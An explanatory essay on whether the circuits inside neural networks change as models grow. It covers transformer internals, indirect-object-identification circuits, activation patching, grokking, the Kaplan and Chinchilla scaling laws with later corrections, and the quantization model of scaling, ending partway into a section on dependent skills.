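# Scaling laws and the circuits inside neural networks: whether learned algorithms change as models grow

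## Background: model size, circuits and four ways a circuit can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. These networks range from small research models with well under a million adjustable numbers to large commercial models with hundreds of billions or more. Larger models generally predict text better. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. They don't describe how the network computes its predictions, or show whether a large network solves a given task in the same way as a small one.

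Mechanistic interpretability studies that second matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Its first detailed successes were in small models, so it matters whether an algorithm found in a small network is still there in a network a thousand times larger.

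### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model first looks up the vector for each token.

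Each position in the sentence then has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer of the network reads this vector, computes a result and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

A layer has two parts. The first contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds it to the running vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head uses separate matrices to determine where it takes information from and what information it takes. The second part is the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron).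 It expands the vector at each position into a longer list of numbers called neurons, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function, and compresses the result back. The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention heads can bring "Mary" from the fourth word of the sentence to the end, where the model uses it.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final running vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to one, which gives each token's probability of coming next.

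Because the layers only add, the logit for "Mary" is a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP (leaving aside a normalisation step). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition, which gives researchers a first indication of which parts of the network push towards which answer.

The width of a transformer is the number of entries in its running vector, and its depth is the number of layers. Width runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each; GPT-3 has 96 layers. Together, width and depth largely fix the parameter count N, the number of adjustable weights. The attention heads of one layer hold about 4 × width² weights and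 an MLP of the usual proportions holds 8 × width², so that, without the embeddings,

N ≈ 12 × depth × width².

Doubling a model's depth doubles N, while doubling its width quadruples N. Two models with the same N can therefore have quite different shapes, which matters when comparing models by size. Here, "size" and "scale" mean N unless data or compute is named.

A network's weights start out random, and training changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. For one token the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and zero when p is 1. Researchers compute the loss on the training set, which the optimiser uses, and on a test set of examples it never uses (mostly called a "validation set" in the grokking literature). A network that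 does well on the training set has generalised if it also does well on the test set, and has memorised its examples if it does badly there.

### What a circuit is and how to test one

A circuit is the part of a network's computation that suffices to produce its behaviour on one task. If the model is represented as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the routes by which the output of one reaches another, a circuit is a subgraph. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour. However, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers usually claim only that the circuit they found is sufficient, not that it is the smallest, which is a problem when comparing the sizes of two circuits.

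The sentence about John and Mary is the standard example. A competent reader continues it with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, calling it indirect object identification. They give an algorithm that suffices for it: find all the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They traced these steps to particular kinds of attention head. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this on, which steers attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The task is still in use, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the right answer is a single token and success is easy to score.

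The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

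Researchers test whether a head matters by changing its output and measuring the effect on the model's score. The crudest method is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant, so zeroing it can lower the score more than losing the relevant information would. Mean ablation avoids some of this excess damage by replacing the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name appears in a given place but removes the information about which name is repeated.

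Activation patching is more precise still. It needs a second, corrupted input that differs from the first in a single respect. Here it is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and save the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved output from step 1.
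3. Measure how far the logit difference has moved from "Mary" towards "John".
4. Repeat for every head of interest.

A large shift means that the head carries information about who is giving the drink to whom. Patching leaves intact whatever the two sentences share (they are in English, they mention a store, a name should come next), so heads that handle only those features will not show up. The choice of corruption therefore determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if one replaces "Mary" with "Alice" and leaves the grammar alone, patching locates the components that represent the name's identity, and no longer those that work out which name plays which role.

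The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If the answer requires both head A and head B, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, so only the necessity test detects them. If either head is enough on its own, breaking one leaves the answer intact, and only the sufficiency test detects them.

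Researchers test a candidate circuit as a whole by corrupting or ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still answers "Mary". If it does, the circuit is faithful. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads and retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, though the test covered only attention heads and left the MLPs untouched. A faithful circuit may still be incomplete, because a complete circuit must also respond as the full model does when further parts are knocked out. When the researchers knocked out deliberately chosen sets of heads, the circuit and the full model responded very differently, so even this much-studied circuit is an incomplete account of a small model. Any result of this kind also holds only for the type of sentence tested.

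### Grokking: a delay, and the algorithm that follows it

Grokking occurs when a network reaches high accuracy on unseen examples long after it has done so on the training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described it in small transformers with 2 layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters. The networks learned tables of operations such as modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with 12. In the best-known run, the task was division modulo 97. (One divided by two is 49 in this system, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves 1.) The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, not as digits, and trained on half of all possible equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near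 1,000,000. The grokking delay is the gap between near-perfect accuracy on the training half and near-perfect accuracy on the other half. It was extreme in this run because the researchers left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights that helps networks generalise, to show how late generalisation can begin.

The delay before a network generalises is not a reliable sign of which algorithm it learns. For modular addition, the network often learns a circuit that represents numbers as angles and adds them. But Power and colleagues observed that, on the same kind of task, training and test accuracy rise much closer together when the training set is larger. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, removed the delay on algorithmic data and produced it on images, language and molecules, where no modular arithmetic is involved. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural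 Networks*, even found it in linear regression, which has no attention heads or layers in which a circuit could form. The presence or absence of a delay in a large model therefore does not establish whether it learned the same algorithm as a small one.

### Four things that can differ between a small and a large model

"Does the circuit stay the same as models grow?" is too vague to answer, because a circuit can change in at least four respects.

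| What can differ | How researchers can establish it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Which components take part | Ablate or patch each head, then test what the important ones do | The head that copies "Mary" is in layer 9 of one model and layer 20 of another |
| How many take part | Count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the full model's score | Three heads copy the name in one model, ten in another |
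| Which algorithm they carry out | Alter an intermediate result and check whether later steps respond as the algorithm predicts | One model drops the repeated name, another drops the most recent one |
| How quantities are represented geometrically | Examine how the internal vectors are arranged | Numbers lie along a line in one model and around a circle in another |

A circuit's components can change while its algorithm does not, and GPT-2 small provides an example within a single model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all of its name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name to the output. Four of the eight most influential of these backup heads closely resembled the original name movers, while the rest behaved in more varied ways. The components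 had changed, but the last step of the algorithm, copying the remaining name, was largely intact.

The same can hold between two models. In a 12-layer model, a head in layer 3 might detect the repeated "John", a head in layer 8 might steer attention away from it, and a head in layer 9 might copy "Mary". In a 40-layer model, heads in layers 11, 22 and 27 might play the same roles. The two models would then follow the same three steps, but they couldn't share components, because a head in one network corresponds to a head in the other only through what it does. A change of components between models of different sizes is therefore almost inevitable and not very informative. It is more useful to check whether both models have heads with the same roles and whether those heads connect in the same order.

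If a larger model uses more heads, it may have several copies of each step, or it may have steps that the small model lacks. The count alone does not show which. The count also depends on the performance threshold used to select the circuit. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that achieves at least 80% of the full model's performance; a threshold of 95% would give larger circuits throughout.

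Two algorithms can give the same answer on every ordinary sentence. Dropping the repeated name and dropping the most recent name both yield "Mary". Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink makes their results differ. Both names now occur twice, so the first algorithm cannot choose between them, but the second still works. Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with less than 1% normally, and an extra sentence about John instead of Mary did not cause a similar increase. This fits an algorithm that relies on repetition, though a model that relied only on repetition would probably make more errors.

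Networks can also represent their inputs with the same geometry but run different algorithms on them. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on modular addition and found two kinds that both arranged the numbers around a circle but then computed the sum differently. Finding a circle in a large model therefore doesn't prove that the model adds angles the way a small one does. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both computations as versions of one more abstract procedure. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" thus depends on how finely one describes it, so a claim that they do means little without a stated level of description.

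The main question is which of the four (the components, their number, the algorithm, the geometry) change as N increases, given a task that both a small and a large model can perform. Two related but separate questions are whether the grokking delay persists in larger models and whether abilities appear suddenly as size increases. Comparing circuits across model sizes requires a task that the small model can already do, but most of the abilities people build large models for are ones that small models lack.

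## The scaling laws of Kaplan and their corrections

This difficulty does not arise with loss, because researchers can measure loss on the same scale for models of any size, from a thousand weights to a billion. They can therefore train a series of ever larger models, plot the loss against N and look for a formula that fits.

### Kaplan's power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding embeddings. They used WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A typical run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each. To isolate the effect of data, they also trained one model on subsets of the text, the smallest with 22 million tokens, and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling.

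The loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, provided that the other two were not limiting the model. In a power law, multiplying the quantity by a given factor changes the loss by the same proportion, whatever the starting value.

| Quantity | Fitted law | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss × 0.95 |
| Training tokens D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss × 0.94 |
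| Compute C, in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each) | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss × 0.97 |

For a model with 100 million parameters and ample data, the law for N gives a loss of 2.83. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which lowers it to 2.68. The (geometric) average probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 5.9% to 6.8%. Each further doubling also lowers the loss by about 5%, so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

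The factor of 0.95 applies to the whole loss, including a part that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening within the range they tested, but they knew the curves had to flatten eventually. Their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the law for compute began to give a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two laws crossed at a loss of about 1.7 per token, which the researchers offered as a rough estimate of the unpredictability of language itself. The model size and amount of data at the crossing were uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

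Their result on shape bears more directly on circuits. With N held fixed, the loss varied by only a few per cent over a wide range of depths and widths. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Yet the two networks can't run the same circuits, because heads in one layer work in parallel. The 6-layer network can therefore chain at most six attention steps, each using the result of the one before. Any circuit with a longer chain in the 48-layer network would have to take another form in the shallow one, and this difference would barely affect the loss.

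Networks with fewer than two layers did not follow the common trend, and the curve of loss against compute had a visible lump where the best network changed from one layer to two. Kaplan and colleagues excluded one-layer networks when they fitted that curve, and they did not explain the lump. It may come from a structural difference large enough to show in the loss, because no attention head in a one-layer network can build on another head's output.

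The trend also depended on how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. When they included the embedding matrix in N, models of different depths fell on separate curves, which merged when they left it out. The choice matters most for small models. A network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters outside the embeddings, but the embedding matrix for their 50,257 tokens adds 6.4 million. In the 48-layer network, it adds only about 5%. Leaving out the embeddings later turned out to have distorted another of their results.

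That other result concerned how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations. A developer with a given C can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

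### The Chinchilla formula

Developers acted on this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG had only about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that such models were far too large for the text they had seen. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

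L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which corresponds to the unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having trained on only D tokens. The sum of these last two is the reducible loss. The floor of 1.69 is strikingly close to Kaplan's guess of 1.7, but the texts and the tokens differ between the studies, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

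The researchers then tested their account with a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Its parameter term is smaller, at 0.052, but its data term is 0.251, and the total is 1.99. So Chinchilla should be the better model despite being a quarter of the size. In tests, it predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection, and it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

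With the floor separated out, doubling N multiplies the parameter term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. For Chinchilla, this lowers a loss of 1.94 by about 0.018, which is less than 1%, compared with Kaplan's 5%. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 describes how the whole loss shrinks, while 0.34 describes only the parameter term, so the two values don't conflict.

The main disagreement was over how to divide compute between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best N for a given C in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each amount of compute, which gave N growing as C^0.50. Second, they fixed compute at nine levels and found the model size with the lowest loss at each, which gave an exponent of 0.49. Third, they derived the best N from the fitted formula, which gave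 0.46. All three results imply that parameters and data should grow in nearly equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for a model about three times larger and about three times as much text. In a direct comparison at 10²¹ operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to what their law recommends, reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to what Kaplan's recommends.

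### An error in the fit

The derivation from the formula is worth following, because it exposed a mistake. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to data leaves the loss unchanged. With C = 6ND fixed, this happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

For Chinchilla, the left side is 0.34 × 0.083 ≈ 0.028 and the right side is 0.28 × 0.163 ≈ 0.046. Adding data would therefore have helped more than adding parameters, so Chinchilla was still too large according to the Chinchilla paper's own formula. The formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20, the ratio that the other two methods support.

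Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, looked for the reason. They had no access to the original results, so they recovered 240 data points from the published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They then refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| Loss for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Original fit | Refit |
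|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

Both sides of the condition now come to about 0.028, so Chinchilla's split is almost exactly optimal. N should grow as C^0.51, which means the three methods now agree.

The original paper made two mistakes. It printed β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and for a typical dataset this rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13%. The larger mistake was in the fitting procedure, which averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains some implausibly narrow error bars, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify.

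The two fits give nearly the same total loss, but the share attributed to limited data is less than half as large in the refit. The formula is therefore much more reliable for predicting the total loss than for dividing it among its sources. Some constants remain uncertain even in the refit, where the estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between 0.73 and 0.5 to how Kaplan's team scheduled the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. The learning rate normally decays towards zero by the end of training. Kaplan's team set this decay for very long runs and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they needed to, so training on less text seemed less effective than it is. The explanation is plausible, but later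 work suggests that it accounts for at most a small part of the gap.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to embeddings, which Kaplan's team left out of both the parameter count N and the training compute C. Embeddings contain most of a small model's parameters and account for much of its calculated training compute, so leaving them out makes the estimated best model size too low when compute is small. The omission hardly matters for large models, so the fitted line of best model size against compute is too steep.

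To test whether this was enough to explain the discrepancy, they assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and rewrote it to exclude embedding parameters. The embedding table grows linearly with width, while the rest of a network with fixed proportions grows with the cube of width, so the table grows as the cube root of the rest. In the Chinchilla family, the two are equal at about 10 million parameters each. They then simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a power law as Kaplan had done. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues, although the law used to simulate the models has an exponent near 0.5.

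Pearce and Song supported this by training five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They measured an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect. The agreement with their simulation is impressive, but the simulation takes a formula fitted to models of at least 70 million parameters and applies it to networks with as few as 790, where nobody had checked it.

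Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's set-up as closely as they could and then corrected it one step at a time, in over 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Before the corrections, they found an exponent of 0.84. They compared this with the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before adjusting for batch size (the number of tokens per training step), which lowered the figure to 0.73.

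The first correction added the computation in the last layer, which Kaplan's estimate had left out. This layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, which requires a large multiplication, whereas looking up a token's vector at the input takes almost no computation. For the smallest models, the estimate missed roughly 90% of the computation. Including the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71.

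The next correction was to the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's team used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many of the small models should have finished training by then, so they needed extra text just to complete the warm-up. This again reduced the best model size at small budgets and made the line too steep. With a warm-up matched to each model's size, the exponent fell to 0.60.

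Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought decisive, only brought the exponent to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser accounted for the rest of the change. With batches of half a million tokens, a small model trained on its optimal compute budget takes only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one further optimiser setting separately for each model size, and the exponent reached 0.50, matching the Chinchilla result. They kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up in this last round, so decay can't be essential to that result. Repeating the steps on a second dataset gave nearly the same series of exponents, ending at 0.52.

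The two accounts differ on how much each factor matters. Pearce and Song treat everything except the embeddings and the small scale as minor, whereas in the runs of Porian and colleagues the last layer explains well under half of the drop. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because it comes from real training runs at sizes that overlap with Kaplan's, although the drop they explain starts from the unadjusted exponent. In both accounts, the errors were largest for the smallest models and tilted the fitted line for all the others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes Kaplan's result to extrapolating from the early part of training instead of from converged runs. That is hard to reconcile with the final experiment of Porian and colleagues, who also took measurements during training and got an exponent of 0.50.

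### The form of the law since then

The Chinchilla formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on a published set of 404 training runs, with models from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and found that extra text helps larger models more. The additive formula therefore works well when parameters and data are in moderate proportion, but is off by several per cent when one is very large relative to the other.

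Their remedy is a single extra exponent k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. With any other value, the effect of data depends on model size, as it did in Kaplan's joint formula for N and D. When the researchers fitted both versions and predicted the loss of models larger than those in the fit, the extra exponent reduced the average error from 1.48% to 0.47%. On a second set of 134 runs of their own, it reduced the error for three models well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. But on the published set the corresponding error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%, so it is not yet clear how much the extra exponent helps far outside the range of the data.

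This matters most for the ratio of tokens to parameters. In the comparison by Videau and colleagues, the two formulas agree on the loss to within a few per cent, but the optimal ratios they give diverge as compute grows and differ by a factor of 100 at the compute of the largest current models.

The equal growth of parameters and data has held up better than any set of constants. Besiroglu and colleagues point to replications by other groups, one of which found that cleaner text requires fewer tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter remains the rule of thumb, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, it only minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may want to train a smaller one for far longer, because it will be cheaper to run. Two models of the same size today may therefore have been trained on very different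 amounts of text, and a comparison of their circuits based only on N will miss this difference.

### What an average over tokens leaves out

These formulas all predict a single number, the loss averaged over every token in a large body of text. Most tokens have little to do with any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a certain kind of arithmetic problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. A circuit would have to make this improvement on about one token in 230 to change the average loss by that much.

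Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this problem, comparing the loss to an economy, whose growth can be smooth without revealing the particular technologies behind it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise notes that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without supplying a causal mechanism. Whether the loss can still be used to predict performance on specific tasks is a separate question, discussed later alongside abilities that appear only in larger models.

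Some of Kaplan's measurements show how much the average loss hides differences between positions in the text. When the team measured loss at each position, modest models trained on stretches of 8 tokens beat the largest ordinary models on the earliest tokens, because all their capacity went to predicting those tokens. The team also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. At the same N, these predicted early tokens as well as transformers did and fell behind only on later ones. These LSTMs have no attention heads, so they must predict the early tokens without a transformer's attention circuits.

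According to the formula, transformers of different sizes can reach the same loss if they are trained on different amounts of data. With the refitted constants, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens should match Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 with half the parameters. The smaller model might use the same circuits in a more compact form, or it might use different ones. The scaling studies can't distinguish these cases because they measured loss and did not examine the networks' internal computations.

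## Why loss falls smoothly, and what the explanations imply about circuits

Two theories of why loss falls with size also describe what changes inside the model. In one, a larger model has learned more skills than a smaller one, while in the other it stores much the same contents with less interference between them. Both theories predict a power law, so we can't tell them apart from the scaling curve alone, but they differ on what should happen to a circuit as the model grows.

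### Skills in discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a network knows comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a method for adding numbers or the ability to continue a numbered list. Their theory has three premises. A network has either learned a quantum or not, with nothing in between. Some quanta help with more tokens than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. Finally, the frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law, much as word frequencies do. (By Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on.)

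The scaling law then follows in four steps:

1. Rank the quanta by frequency of use. The k-th has frequency p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ, where ζ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one.
2. Assume that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a.
3. A network with the first n quanta has an average loss of a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …). The sum is the share of tokens whose quantum the network lacks.
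4. For large n, an integral approximates this sum and gives n^−α / (αζ). The loss above the floor a is therefore proportional to n^−α.

The following example uses α = 1, which is steeper than in any real language model but keeps the numbers simple. The loss is 1 on tokens whose quantum is missing and 0 on all others.

| Quanta learned | Loss on tokens that need quantum 3 | Loss on tokens that need quantum 10 | Average loss | Average relative to the row above |
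|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.392 | |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.240 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.51 |

The loss on any one kind of token drops in a single step, but the average loss declines smoothly. Each successive doubling of n comes closer to halving the average, which is the rate for a loss proportional to n^−1.

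If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. Rare quanta reach that number only in large datasets, which gives a data exponent of α/(1+α), always smaller than the parameter exponent. The original Chinchilla constants roughly agree with this, since a parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25 and the fitted value was 0.28. The corrected constants don't, because their data exponent is slightly larger than their parameter exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes these two exponents equal, which according to the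 paper fits published results better.

The theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta, but in practice a larger network learns more from the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) starts from the same derivation and combines the two limits in one formula, but presents this combination as a smooth interpolation rather than a consequence of the theory.

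### A task made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tried the theory on an artificial task, multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of 500 control bits and 100 task bits. One control bit is on, and it identifies the subtask. Each of the 500 subtasks has its own set of three task bits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The researchers made the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4 and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

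The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, training steps and data, but the loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. Larger networks solved more subtasks, approximately in order of frequency. The theory predicts that a subtask ten times rarer than another will take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about 6.5 times as long. The average loss therefore fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

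The mechanism works when the data consist of separate subtasks with power-law frequencies. The researchers built their data that way, so the experiment can't show that ordinary text has this structure.

### The search for quanta in language models

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests this on text with Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI trained on the same documents. It examines the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. If each token depended on one quantum, its loss should drop once, at the size where models acquire that quantum. The loss on some tokens did drop once, but most tokens improved at several sizes.

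Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on several quanta, which would explain why the loss on many tokens falls gradually. But a sum of enough small steps can imitate any gradual curve, so gradual curves would no longer be evidence against the theory. The researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops may also be chance differences between training runs, because there was only one model of each size.

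The researchers also looked for the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a probability above 90%, leaving out those it could get right by copying a repeated phrase. For each token, they computed the gradient, the list of small weight changes that would most reduce the loss on it. Tokens whose predictions rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so the researchers grouped the tokens by gradient similarity, often into 400 clusters. Many clusters made sense. In one, each token was the next number in a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. Most clusters involved a single output token, usually predicted for the same reason each time.

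The theory also predicts cluster sizes. From the Pythia loss curve, Michaud and colleagues expected cluster size to fall with rank as a power of −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They count this as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, but it is weak support. The predicted loss depends on how much steeper than −1 the slope is, and 0.24 is three times 0.08. Their expected slope also comes from a fit to the whole loss, while the derivation concerns only the loss above the floor. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 would give an expected slope of −1.34, and −1.24 would agree with that too. On the parity task, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, the same procedure gave −1.1.

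A more basic objection is that the researchers chose the number of clusters. Their method, spectral clustering, divides the tokens into as many groups as requested, whether or not the network has that many separate parts. They also did not compare clusters across the Pythia sizes, because the method required too much computation for large models. They therefore did not test the claim that matters most for circuits, that a larger model has the same quanta as a smaller one and some more.

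### When skills depend on each other

The original theory treats quanta as independent, but many skills build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revises the theory so that a network next learns the accessible quantum with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, where difficulty depends on what the network can already do. For example, computing x⁸ is hard from scratch but easier for a network that has learned to square numbers, since it can square three times.

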